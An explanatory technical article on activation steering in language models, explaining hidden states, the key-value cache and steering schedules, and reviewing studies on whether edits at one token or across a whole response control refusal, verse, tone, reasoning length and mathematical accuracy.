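# Steering one token or the whole response: where to edit a language model's hidden states

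## How a language model writes text and what a steering edit changes

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a fixed vector (a list of numbers) to some of the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It doesn't require retraining the model or rewording the request. People have used it to make models more polite, less toxic, more truthful and more likely to refuse dangerous requests.

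Some researchers make such an edit once, just before the response begins, while others keep editing until the response ends. One argument for continuing is that the numbers at the last point of the text mostly serve to choose the next word, while a tone, a style or a sound line of reasoning extends over a whole response. An edit aimed at any of these would therefore have to continue throughout the response. The argument is plausible, but it needs checking because editing everywhere can damage the text. Assessing it requires a fairly exact picture of what happens inside a model between one word and the next.

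### Tokens, layers and attention

A language model works with tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It receives a prompt, computes a probability for every token that could come next, and picks one. As *Prompt Cache* (2023) describes, the model then appends that token to the prompt and uses the longer text as input to pick another, repeating this until it produces a special end token or meets some other stopping condition. Each round adds one token, so a 300-token response takes 300 rounds.

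Most current models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model that Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered towards shorter reasoning, has 28 of them. At every layer the model holds one vector for each token, and this vector is the token's hidden state, also called an activation. In Qwen3-1.7B a hidden state has 2,048 numbers. In notation close to that of Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, a layer updates the hidden state h_i of token i in two steps:

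u_i = h_i + Attention(h_1, …, h_i)

new h_i = u_i + MLP(u_i)

The attention step brings in information from other tokens. The MLP, a small neural network, then processes each token separately. Each step adds its result to the existing vector, so the hidden state acts as a running total. Researchers call the sequence of totals the residual stream. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into probabilities for the next token. The hidden states of earlier tokens affect these probabilities only through attention.

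Attention works by matching. From each hidden state the model computes three further vectors: a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it compares the query q of token i with the key k_j of each available token j, which gives a weight

a_j = exp(q·k_j / √d)

where d is the length of the key vectors. It then averages the values of those tokens, using the weights. A token whose key fits the query well contributes a lot to the average, and a token whose key fits badly contributes almost nothing. In these models attention is causal, meaning that the average covers token i and the tokens before it, never the tokens after it.

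Because the model is causal, later tokens cannot affect a token's hidden states, so those states stay the same as the text grows. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) sets out this property formally. The model can therefore store the keys and values of all past tokens in a key-value cache and compute only the new token on each round. According to *Beyond Speedup* (2026), recomputing everything takes an amount of work per round that grows with the square of the text's length, while with the cache the work grows only in proportion to the length. The cache affects only speed when nobody has edited the model, but once somebody edits hidden states, keeping them and recomputing them can give different text.

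### The steering formula

Most steering edits fit one formula, here in the notation of Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*:

h'_t = h_t + m_t·α·v

Here h_t is the hidden state of the token at position t in one chosen layer, v is the steering vector and α is the strength. The switch m_t is 1 at the positions that receive the edit and 0 at all others, and the rule that sets it is the schedule. A negative α pushes the hidden state away from v. Eshraghi and colleagues use this to suppress an unwanted behaviour such as toxicity.

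The edit is usually made at a layer in the middle of the stack or a little above it, so that the remaining layers can incorporate the change. At the edited position, every layer above the edit computes with an altered state. The layers below have already run, so their outputs don't change.

Steering strength has no common unit, so a strength of 1 means different things in different papers, which makes them hard to compare. Vitenko multiplies α by the length of the current hidden state, so at α = 1 the added vector is as long as the state. Zhu and Zhu set strength as a multiple of the average length of hidden states at the chosen layer, and try multiples from 0.01 to 10. *Steering Awareness* (2025) keeps the vector at the length computed from the data and multiplies it by α.

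The vector itself most often comes from a difference in means. The researcher collects examples that show a behaviour and examples that lack it, runs them all through the model, records a hidden state for each at the same layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = (mean state with the behaviour) − (mean state without it)

Suppose each hidden state had two numbers instead of thousands. Two polite sentences give (4, 6) and (6, 4), with mean (5, 5). Two rude ones give (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). Subtracting the rude mean from the polite one gives (3, 4), a vector of length 5. Many researchers shrink it to length 1, here (0.6, 0.8), and use α to set the size of the edit. With α = 5, the edit moves the average rude state exactly onto the average polite one. Real cases use the same arithmetic with more numbers and more sentences. Zhu and Zhu build each of their vectors for safety,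 sentiment and politeness from 100 sentences of each kind. When the examples come in matched pairs, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector, as Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) point out in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*.

Subtraction removes what the two groups share on average but keeps all their differences, including unwanted ones. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, guarded against this when they built a vector for pleasant versus unpleasant states. They found the ten main directions along which emotionally neutral passages vary and removed them from the difference.

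### Reading positions and writing positions

An example sentence has one hidden state per token at each layer, so someone has to choose which states go into the average. The token positions that supply them are called the reading positions. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) calls this choice the "readout policy" and treats it as a distinct design decision. Zhu and Zhu read at the final prompt token. Berg and Kaiser average the states of all tokens in a passage, which is called mean pooling. The writing positions are defined separately, as the positions where m_t = 1 when the model later runs with the vector.

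Researchers combine read and write positions in different ways. The experiments in *Steering Awareness* read and write at the final prompt token. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) reads where generation starts and writes at every position. Contrastive activation addition, a widely used method, reads at the last token of each example and writes at every position during generation, according to the summary in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Berg and Kaiser read whole passages and write over whole turns of a conversation.

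Evidence about where to read a vector does not necessarily show where to write it. An experiment in *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) isolates the effect of the reading position. The task was multiple choice, with a scenario followed by a question and options. One vector was read at the end of the scenario, before the question, and another just before the answer. Both were written at the same layer and position, just before the answer. The vector from the end of the scenario shifted the probabilities of the options by 91.5% less than the other did, on a standard measure of the distance between distributions. Scaling it to the same length as the other vector did not make it effective, and writing it at the end of the scenario, where it had been read, had almost no effect on the measure tested there. The result shows that a vector can fail because of where it was read, regardless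 of the schedule for applying it. The task involved only single-token choices, so the experiment does not show what would happen over a paragraph.

Belitsky and colleagues edit the key-value store itself, once, after the model has processed the prompt. On most of their datasets, the edit worked best when they applied it to the same token from which they had read the vector, typically the last token of the prompt template.

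### Six prompt tokens and four generated ones

Take the prompt "How was the train ride?" and count it as six tokens, with the question mark as the sixth. Suppose the unedited model replies "Slow but it arrived", four tokens at positions 7 to 10. The final prompt token is then at position 6. (In a chat model a template surrounds the user's words, so the final prompt token is usually a piece of the template, such as the line break after the label that opens the model's turn.)

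The model uses the hidden state at each position to choose the token at the next position. It uses the state at position 6 to choose its first word, "Slow", then the state at position 7, where "Slow" now sits, to choose "but", and so on. The model uses the state at position 10 only if it generates an eleventh token, which may just be the end token.

With that in mind, the main schedules look like this:

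| Schedule | m_t at positions 1–6 (prompt) | m_t at positions 7–10 (response) | m_t at any later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-time edit | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Five-token prefix | 0 0 0 0 0 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 0 |
| Continuous edit | 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 |
| Prompt-only edit | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Full-sequence edit | 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 1 1 1 1 | 1 |

The five-token prefix follows Zhu and Zhu's count, which starts at the final prompt token, so it covers that token and the first four generated ones. It reaches the end of this short response but would stop before the end of a longer one.

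A strictly continuous edit doesn't affect the first word of the response, because the model generates "Slow" from the state at position 6, which the edit leaves unchanged. If the response were a single word, the edit would do nothing. Many implementations avoid this by starting one position earlier. Zhu and Zhu's "full steering" runs from the final prompt token to the end, which is the continuous edit plus position 6.

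The names papers use for where they steer can be confusing. In *A Coin Flip Per Token* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026), "full steering" means m_t = 1 at every position. The paper also tests a leading window that covers the first 32 or 64 tokens, counted from the start of the text, which is different from a prefix that starts where the prompt ends. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) has two modes, "all" for the prompt and response together and "response" for generated tokens only. With any paper, it is safest to work out which positions have m_t = 1 and which have m_t = 0.

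A fair comparison of schedules has to find a suitable steering strength α for each one, because a strength that suits one set of token positions may not suit another. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) compares edits at four sets of positions. For a Gemma model, the largest steering factor it used was 50 at the last prompt token alone, 5 over all prompt tokens, 3 over the prompt and response together, and 50 over the response tokens alone. The number of edited positions therefore cannot be the only thing that limits the strength.

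The table covers only the simplest rules. Vitenko switches m_t on only at paragraph breaks. Eshraghi and colleagues set each m_t at random. Other schedules gradually reduce the strength as the response goes on.

### Two meanings of "the last token"

The common description "we steer the last token" can refer to two quite different experiments. *Steering* (Loftus, Gandikota and Troitskii, 2024) discusses an example of each. To get a code model to predict the right type for a variable, Francesca Lucchetti and Arjun Guha added a vector to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, from which the model predicts the type. To make generated text less toxic, Shashwat Singh and colleagues changed the last hidden state at every step of generation. Loftus and colleagues suggest that the toxicity method may have fallen short of the best results because Singh and colleagues fitted it to last-token states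 and then applied it at each step.

The first meaning is a one-time edit. The second depends on whether the software keeps an edited token's keys and values or recomputes them, a detail that papers often leave out.

Go back to the train ride, and suppose the code adds α·v to the state of whichever token is last, on every round.

With the key-value store switched on, round one processes positions 1 to 6 and edits position 6. In the layers above the edit, the model computes keys and values from the edited state and stores them. Round two processes only position 7 and edits it. When position 7 attends to position 6 in those layers, it uses the stored keys and values, which include the effect of the edit. By the time the model has chosen its fourth word, it has edited positions 6 to 9, and their keys and values remain in the store. The result is a continuous edit that starts one position before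 the first generated word.

Without the store, round two processes positions 1 to 7 from scratch. The last token is now at position 7, so the edit applies there, and the state at position 6 is recomputed without it. Round three edits position 8 and recomputes position 7 without the edit. Each round therefore edits exactly one state, and no later token attends to an edited state. The edit still influences each new word directly, but earlier edits affect later words only through the text they helped produce.

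A one-time edit can have the same problem. If the model recomputes the prompt on every round and the code edits position 6 only on the first, the edit is gone by the second word. A full-sequence edit persists whether the model stores the old states or recomputes them, at least when the code adds the vector at every token position on every round, as in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026).

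Ordinary generation software keeps the store, so editing "the last token at every step" is usually a continuous edit. It would help if more papers were as explicit as *Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (2026), which defines separate settings for editing all positions, the prompt, and the final prompt position. It also states that earlier edited states keep acting through the store after the direct edit stops.

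### Two routes to later words

Suppose a one-time edit at position 6, with a vector for cheerfulness, changes the reply from "Slow but it arrived" to "Lovely, thank you" (four tokens, counting the comma). The edit acts directly on only the first token, but it can affect the other three in two ways, which Berg and Kaiser call the hidden-state channel and the text channel. In the hidden-state channel, the later tokens attend to position 6, whose keys and values in the upper layers have changed. In the text channel, the later tokens follow the word "Lovely", and a reply that opens with "Lovely" tends to continue cheerfully even without an edit.

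The distinction affects the argument for editing everywhere. If the hidden state at the last token were used only to predict the next word, the first route would carry almost none of the edit's effect, and an early edit could shape a long response only by producing the right opening words.

Isolating the first route, through stored states, requires the text to be the same with and without the edit. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) reports such a case. A model was picking a number, and a brief edit in layer 29 while it processed the prompt changed its answer from 17 to 15. Both answers start with 1, and the edit was off by the time the model processed that digit, so the change in the second digit had to come through stored states. The edit came after layer 29's attention step, so only the keys and values in layers 30 to 35 could differ. Exchanging stored entries between the two runs could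 bring 17 back. Exchanging values alone accounted for about 54% of the shift, and keys alone for about 14%.

Berg and Kaiser use the same logic over longer text. Their models visited two meaningless "zones" six times each and wrote a few sentences on every visit, with a vector for pleasant or unpleasant feeling switched on for one zone only. The model then chose a zone with steering off, and the researchers subtracted the log probability of the other zone from that of the steered zone. They computed this figure once with the store left over from the steered conversation, and once after running the identical transcript through the model without steering, which replaces every edited state with a clean one. The second figure measures the effect of the words, and the difference between the two figures measures the effect of the hidden states. They found both effects. In a second version, the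 model wrote all its text without steering, and the researchers added the vector only while the model processed the finished transcript. The hidden-state effect appeared again, so it did not depend on steered wording. It was robust in five of the seven models tested, but not in Qwen3-32B or Gemma-3-27B.

Vitenko ran a similar comparison and found that edits had almost no effect through the store. The test used 789 steered answers to hard questions, 1.93 million tokens in all. The model processed each answer twice with the same words, once with the edits at paragraph breaks and once without. Right after an edited break, the edit changed the next token's probability by a median factor of 793, but these tokens made up only about 1% of the total. For the rest, which the edits could affect only through the store, the median ratio of the two probabilities was 1.00, and 99.1% of ratios lay between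 0.8 and 1.2.

The two findings are compatible. Berg and Kaiser edited every token of whole turns and then looked at one choice that the vector was likely to affect. Vitenko edited a few scattered tokens and looked at all the others, most of which had little to do with the vector's purpose. How much of an edit's effect reaches later text through the stored states seems to depend on how many of those states were edited and on what the model has to choose later, though neither experiment varied these two factors separately. Experiments that let a model continue writing after an early edit cannot separate the effect of the stored states from the effect of the text already written, as Zhu and Zhu acknowledge about their own.

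## Behaviour of one token, of an opening and of a whole response

How far into a response an early edit's effect lasts depends partly on what the edit is meant to change. Answering "hot" with its antonym, "cold", takes one word, but making a reply cheerful seems to involve every word in it. Much of the case for editing at every token relies on this difference.

### Judging a behaviour and deciding it

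A response is a sequence of tokens y_1, …, y_T, and B(y_1, …, y_T) is the score a reader would give it for some behaviour, such as correctness or cheerfulness. The behaviour is token-local if one token determines the score, whatever the other tokens are. It is global if the reader must read the whole response to score it.

Neither definition mentions how the model arrived at its text. To bring that in, fix the first t tokens, let the model finish the response many times, and average the scores:

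V_t = average of B, given y_1, …, y_t

If V_t jumps at one token and hardly moves afterwards, that token determined the behaviour. A behaviour can therefore depend on one early token even if judging it requires the whole response. When V_t settles within the first few tokens, it is reasonable to call it a behaviour of the opening.

Here is a rough sorting of seven examples:

| Behaviour | What a reader has to check | Where the choice mostly falls |
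|---|---|---|
| Antonym of "hot" | The answer word | The first token, or the first few if the word splits |
| Refusal | The opening, and that no help follows it | The first few tokens |
| Language of a reply | Every word | The first word, with a chance of slipping at any later one |
| Past tense | Every main verb | The first verb, then each later verb |
| Cheerful tone | The whole reply | No single place, though the opening counts for a lot |
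| Format of the final answer | The last line | One or a few tokens, possibly thousands after the prompt |
| Length of reasoning | The total number of tokens | Every point at which the model could stop |

Even a one-word answer, such as an antonym, may span several tokens, as when a model stores "Purple" as "Pur" and "ple". *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic* (2023) compares 100 words that remain one token when capitalised with 100 that split into several. An edit meant to capitalise the word raised the probability of the correct first token less for the words that split.

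A response that starts with "Sorry" usually goes on to refuse. In an example from Zhu and Zhu, one edit at the final prompt token made the model produce that word, and the model then completed the refusal without further edits. The hidden states can still vary greatly within a refusal. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), the states at "I cannot help" align with a refusal vector, while those at "hack into your friend's Instagram account", which names the request being refused, point the other way.

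The language of a reply is a harder case. The first French word makes a second one very likely, but a model can still switch to another language. *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024) reports that English appeared in 5 of 15 answers to Chinese prompts, with 9 switching points among 1,500 generated tokens. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) notes that these slips can affect a word, a line or an entire response, even when the user has named the language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) reports that at switching points in Qwen3-8B, a token in the wrong language ranked first 56.74% of the time, but one in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time. Correcting the model at those few points might be enough, if they can be detected.

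Keeping a response in the past tense poses the same problem on a smaller scale, because the model can get the tense of each new verb wrong. *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025) therefore adds its tense vector at every generation step.

The format of a final answer is also hard to classify. Whether a model puts its answer in a box may depend on one token, so the behaviour is close to token-local, but that token can come after pages of reasoning, far from the final prompt token. Zhu and Zhu's brief early edits still influenced the format.

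Reasoning length is a global behaviour because it is a count of all the reasoning tokens. The model stops reasoning when it generates an end marker. Suppose it has the same probability s of doing so at every step. The average length is then 1/s, so s = 0.001 gives 1,000 tokens and s = 0.002 gives 500. That change in s is too small to notice at any one step, but it halves the average length if it applies at every step. In this simple model, changing the length would require influence at many steps, so length is a good test of the argument for editing everywhere.

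### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. The hidden state at the last token mainly serves the choice of the next token.
2. A steering vector inherits the scope of the position from which it was read. A vector read at one token captures what matters for one token.
3. The effect of a single edit weakens as the response grows.
4. Global behaviour needs influence at many steps of generation.

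Therefore, to change a global behaviour, edit every position.

Different researchers have put forward different parts of this argument. Premise 1 seems to be mostly a background assumption. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) comes close to it by labelling each hidden state with the token it is used to predict. That label is accurate but doesn't describe what else the state contains. *Future Lens* (2023) tests whether a single state also holds information about later tokens. *DISCO* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view to premise 1 and reads its vectors at the final token because that state has the entire sequence in context.

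The common practice of reading a vector from a single token rests on something like premise 2. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, a survey by Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), describes single-token reading as a way to isolate a behaviour in one token, such as "yes" or "no", and avoid the noise of open-ended text. It adds that some researchers use more tokens when they want more general representations. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* (2026) varies only the tokens from which it reads vectors for 512 concepts in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and reports a massive gap in how well the concepts can be steered. This shows that some tokens are better sources of vectors than others, but not that a vector read at one token works for only one token.

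Another survey, *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), contains both premise 3 and the conclusion. It recommends steering at every step because the effect diminishes during generation, but it also notes that editing the first token alone can be very effective and does less harm to the text. Bartoszcze and colleagues describe a process that would counteract the fading. Once steering has made the first word more positive, that word makes the following words more positive too, so steering each of them can overshoot. They give this as the reason some methods steer only at the start or reduce the strength as they go. Both processes could operate at once, and which is stronger has to be determined by experiment.

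For premise 4, *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* says that steering at successive positions lets an edit influence predictions throughout a response. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026) go further in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, arguing that verse style and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) are "diffused across many tokens", so no single word can represent them. For the conclusion, Eshraghi and colleagues call steering at every position the standard approach, but practice varies. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* cites earlier work that edits only the last prompt token.

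The conclusion doesn't quite follow even if we grant all four premises. Premise 2 concerns where to read a vector, which doesn't determine where to write it. Acting at many steps also doesn't require acting at every position, since a vector that nudges one token in twenty acts at many steps too.

The word "influence" raises a larger problem. Cheerfulness has to show in many words, so something must make cheerful words likely when the model chooses them, but it need not be a new edit. An instruction such as "answer cheerfully" occupies a few tokens of the prompt, and the model can attend to them at every later step. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) replaces instructions about properties like a reply's language, length or format with one learned token each. If a few tokens can govern a response, a few edited states might do so too. The argument therefore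 needs a stronger version of premise 4, that global behaviour requires an *edit* at many steps, and experiments can test that.

### Looking for the heads that control verse

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues give the best statement of premise 4 and a useful test of it. To find which parts of a model control a concept that runs through a long response, they looked at attention heads. Each layer of a transformer has several heads, which are attention operations that run side by side, each with its own queries, keys and values.

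Their method, Generative Causal Mediation, starts from pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as "Respond in prose. What is truth?" and "Respond in verse. What is truth?" The model writes a long response to each. The researchers then run the prose prompt again, but replace the output of one head with the output it had on the verse prompt, a technique called patching. They don't let the model write freely at this point. They measure how probable the two existing responses have become:

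effect of head Z = log P(verse response | prose prompt, Z patched) − log P(prose response | prose prompt, Z patched)

The log probability of a response is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens, so the measure covers the whole text and no judge has to decide which words count as verse. The researchers rank all heads by this effect and steer only the top few per cent.

They also tried two less demanding versions. Attribution patching uses a linear approximation to estimate the effects of all heads at once. A knockout sets a head's output to zero and needs no contrasting prompt. For comparison, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish the two kinds of text using a head's output at the final token of the combined prompt and response. They then steered the heads with the most accurate probes. As a second baseline, they steered randomly chosen heads.

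The three tasks were to make a model refuse harmless requests, criticise work the user had praised more heavily, and write verse. Each task had 50 pairs of prompts. The models were SOLAR-10.7B, OLMo-2-13B and Qwen1.5-14B. Llama-3.1-70B scored the steered responses, and a response counted as a success only if it got top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

| Way of choosing heads | Average success rate |
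|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0.40 |
| Attribution patching | 0.40 |
| Linear probes | 0.34 |
| Random choice | 0.27 |
| Knockouts | 0.26 |

These averages look low because they cover 120 combinations of strength and number of heads, including many that were too weak or too strong. With a good combination, steering at most 5% of heads succeeded at least 80% of the time, except for refusal in SOLAR. The advantage over probes was clearest with difference-in-means vectors, where at least one version of the method beat a baseline in 94% of comparisons, against 44% with a trained edit. Probes also did better in some cases. When the researchers overwrote head outputs with their average on verse prompts, heads chosen by probes scored 0.45 on verse in Qwen, against 0.20 for those chosen by activation patching.

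The result may not be due to the use of whole responses, so it doesn't clearly support premise 2. The two approaches also differ in method: patching intervenes in the model, while a probe only finds correlations. Knockouts score heads on the same long responses, yet they did no better than selecting heads at random. Also, because the formula uses a sum, a head that makes each of 200 tokens slightly more likely can get the same score as one that greatly favours the first two words. A high score therefore doesn't show that the head's influence extends over the response.

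Where the researchers steered matters for premise 4. They computed a vector for each token position of the prompt and applied it at that position, with no edits during the response. These edits produced verse, refusals and criticism. Such concepts do extend over many tokens, as Sankaranarayanan and colleagues maintain, but controlling them did not require an edit at each step.

Steering also did not always require the right heads. In Qwen, adding the unamplified difference-in-means vectors to all heads at once succeeded 94% of the time on refusal, 100% on criticism and 94% on verse. For criticism, even steering a random 3% of heads could reach 100%. Success was lower on new kinds of prompt, between 10% and 30% for criticism and between 20% and 80% for verse, depending on the model.

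Editing the prompt can matter even when a method already edits the entire response. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes steering Qwen3.6-27B towards compassion or honesty against a system prompt that asked for the reverse. Peak scores for both traits were about 80 when the prompt and response were edited, but editing the response alone reduced them to about 65 for compassion and 50 for honesty. The proposed explanation is that editing the prompt weakens the opposing instruction before generation begins. Editing the response alone already influenced the output continuously but scored lower, so the result favours a full-sequence edit for a reason that premise 4 leaves out.

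### Better mathematics from the word "To"

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* that a large improvement in mathematical accuracy came mostly from one word, even though sound reasoning seems to be a behaviour of the whole response, since a solution can fail at any line.

In one experiment, researchers kept the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B fixed and trained a single vector by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. The vector was added to the model's hidden states at every step. They repeated this for each layer separately and averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. The original model scored 14.3 when it sampled its answers. Ordinary training of all its weights raised the score to 43.8, and a vector at the last layer raised it to 29.4, just over half as large a gain.

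An edit at the last layer is unusually easy to interpret. No later layer processes the change, so the vector only makes some tokens more likely and others less. The edit also does not change the stored keys and values, so it can affect later words only through the text. Sinii and colleagues compared the vector with the direction for each token in the vocabulary and found that "To" was the closest match. On 1,000 problems, the vector increased probability most for "To" as the first word of the answer.

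They then dropped the vector and put "To" at the end of each prompt instead. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the vector's gain. Most of the vector's benefit came from the first step, even though it was applied at every step of every solution.

Sampling accounts for part of the gap, since the untrained model scored 24.8 when it always took its most probable token instead of sampling. Adding "To" still helped by a similar amount in that setting. In Llama-3.1-8B, the last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap. It favoured "Step" as the opening, but without sampling, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that the vector, which stays on throughout the response, also disturbed later steps.

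Vectors at other layers affected more than the opening word. Those at several middle layers of the Qwen model scored about 40. The vector one layer below the last also raised the probability of "To", but elsewhere in the solution it made words such as "calculations" more likely relative to "solution", which may have kept the model from finishing too early. So the opening word accounts for much of the improvement, and the remaining 14 points between the last-layer vector and full training must come from something else.

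### One first word and a thousand more tokens

Prefixing "To" does not show how the word has its effect. It may only lead to a better second word, which leads to a better third. *Beyond the Opening* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) separated the first word from the text that follows it, using reasoning length as the behaviour.

Liu and colleagues used three models that had been trained to reason on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. These models nearly always begin their reasoning with "Okay", "Alright", "To" or "First", and reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be much longer. The researchers took reasoning that began with one of those two words, replaced only that word, kept the next 199 tokens unchanged, and let the model continue.

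| Model | Remaining tokens, original first word | Remaining tokens, changed to "To" | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 88.6%, 86.3% |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 94.8%, 93.7% |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 89.0%, 86.6% |

These figures are for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The small drop in accuracy suggests that the swap didn't simply break the reasoning. The reverse swap lengthened the reasoning. Changing a short opening to "Okay" increased the number of remaining tokens from 48 to 510 in Qwen-1.5B, but only from 43 to 75 in Qwen-7B. The effect was far weaker on programming problems, where the shorter openings cut the remaining length by 5% to 13%.

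So the first word kept its influence even when the next 199 words did not reflect the change. To find where that influence was strongest, Liu and colleagues compared the model's next-token probabilities at each position under two different first words, keeping the rest of the text fixed. The probabilities barely differed at most positions. The most sensitive 10% of positions accounted for roughly 69% to 82% of the total difference, and the model also attended more to the first word at these positions.

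They tested the connection by preventing the model from attending to the first word at sensitive positions. This reduced the gap in length between responses that open with "First" and those that open with "Okay" by 51% to 96%, even though they blocked attention at no more than about 23% of positions, and often at far fewer. Blocking it at every third position, regardless of sensitivity, reduced the gap less. In a second test, they kept "First" as the opening word but, at sensitive positions only, sampled from the probabilities the model would have had after "Okay". This made the reasoning 3.7 to 7.9 times as long.

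This is a fairly direct answer to the simple model of stopping, in which a small influence had to act at every step. Influence at later steps does matter, because blocking it removes much of the effect, but it acts mainly at a minority of steps. The model supplies it by attending back to one token, so no further intervention is needed. Liu and colleagues changed a word rather than a hidden state, so a steering vector at the same position might not last as well. All three models learned from the same teacher, and other families may behave differently.

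### Four per cent of the tokens

The first word of a response can't contain a plan for a problem the model has barely begun. In *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens*, Shen, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked how many later tokens need correcting before a weak model reasons like a stronger one.

Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a small model without reasoning training, wrote solutions while Qwen3-8B, a larger reasoning model, computed its own probabilities for each next token. When the two disagreed sharply, the larger model chose that one token, and the smaller model then continued. A disagreement counted as sharp if its score exceeded a fixed threshold and also stood out from the scores just before it.

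Across six mathematics benchmarks, the larger model chose about 4% of tokens. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) rose from 36.0% to 61.4%. A version of the small model with reasoning training scored 64.1%, so the corrections closed about 91% of the gap. Pass@8 is a generous measure, and the corrections closed only a little over half of the gap in average single-attempt accuracy, which rose from 13.0% to 29.1%, against 43.4% for the trained version. When the larger model chose about 13% of tokens, the corrected model outperformed the trained one on both measures.

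The choice of tokens made a large difference:

| Tokens chosen by the larger model | Share of tokens | Accuracy | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 13.0% | 36.0% |
| At random | 25% | 26.4% | 55.2% |
| The beginning only | 25% | 25.7% | 58.4% |
| At sharp disagreements | about 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% |

Many of the useful corrections were words that plan or check, such as "Wait" or "But". The researchers classified 33.3% of the corrections as planning words, compared with 1.9% of the base model's text. Once the small model had the right approach, it could mostly do the arithmetic by itself. In a pair of Llama models, the same recovery of Pass@8 required correcting about 20% of tokens, so the 4% figure does not apply to every model pair.

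This is evidence against editing everywhere, but it gives little support to editing only once. The sharpest disagreements clustered early, yet replacing the entire first quarter of the text worked less well than making a few corrections where the models disagreed. In a solution of 1,000 tokens, 4% is still 40 separate choices. The larger model also based each choice on the whole solution so far, whereas a steering vector is the same every time. Shen and colleagues replaced tokens rather than editing hidden states, so they identified where a correction is valuable but did not show that a fixed vector could provide it.

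Vitenko offers some evidence that a fixed vector can work at scattered points, at least for a simpler trait. Edits at about 36 paragraph breaks per answer removed 99% to 100% of detected expressions of doubt, as reliably in the fiftieth paragraph as in the first. Doubt can return in any paragraph, but the vector was applied again at each break. The tokens between breaks needed no edits, though the experiment doesn't show whether fewer edits would have been enough. Eshraghi and colleagues give a reason to expect this more widely. Many tokens in a response already agree with the target behaviour, and pushing them further changes little except the quality of the text.

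## What the hidden state at the last token contains

The way models are trained gives some support to Premise 1, that the hidden state at the last token mainly serves to choose the next token. The support is strongest at the final layer and weaker in the middle layers, where most steering takes place.

### What training does to a hidden state

A language model learns by predicting the next token at every position of existing text. Training lowers this sum over all positions t:

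loss = −Σ log P(token t+1 | tokens 1 to t)

The model computes the probability of token t+1 from the final-layer state at position t. Later tokens cannot attend to this state because no layers follow it, so it affects only the term for token t+1 in the training loss. Training therefore optimizes the final-layer state only for predicting the next token.

A state in a middle layer also affects the terms for tokens t+2, t+3 and so on, because the layer above computes keys and values from it and later tokens attend to these. The formula doesn't determine how much of the vector serves the next token and how much serves later ones, so only experiments can settle premise 1.

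Predicting one token can also require information about the whole text. In "How was the train ride?", the question mark at position 6 is the only token that can attend to all six. The model chooses the first word of its reply, "Slow", from the state there, so that state has to reflect both the question and its subject. If a model opens with "Sorry" only when a request is dangerous, the state it chooses that word from has to differ between dangerous and harmless requests.

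### Three claims inside the premise

People who say that the last state is "local" may mean any of three things:

| Claim about the last state | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| It contains no global information | A simple classifier that finds such information there |
| It contains global information, but weakly or in a form that is hard to read | Last-token reading that does as well as averaging over many tokens |
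| The information is readable, but editing the state does not control the behaviour | A vector from the last token that changes a whole response |

The usual tool for the first two is a linear probe, which scores a hidden state h for some property, such as whether a review is positive, by taking its dot product with a fixed direction w. A common metric for probes is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A high AUROC shows that the hidden state contains information about the property, but a low one is inconclusive because a different layer or another kind of classifier might have worked.

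The case for editing every position depends mostly on the claim about control. Most of the experiments are about reading.

### Where averaging beats the last token

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, compared how much information about a scene is in single hidden states and in averages of them. They prompted Qwen3-14B to imagine what an image caption describes and recorded the final-layer state at each of the 128 tokens it generated. They did this for 1,024 captions and ran the matching images through a vision model. If the vision model gives two images similar vectors, a state or average that captures the scene should also be similar for their two captions. On a measure of this agreement, where 1 is perfect, the average of all 128 states scored 0.411 and the best single position scored 0.291.

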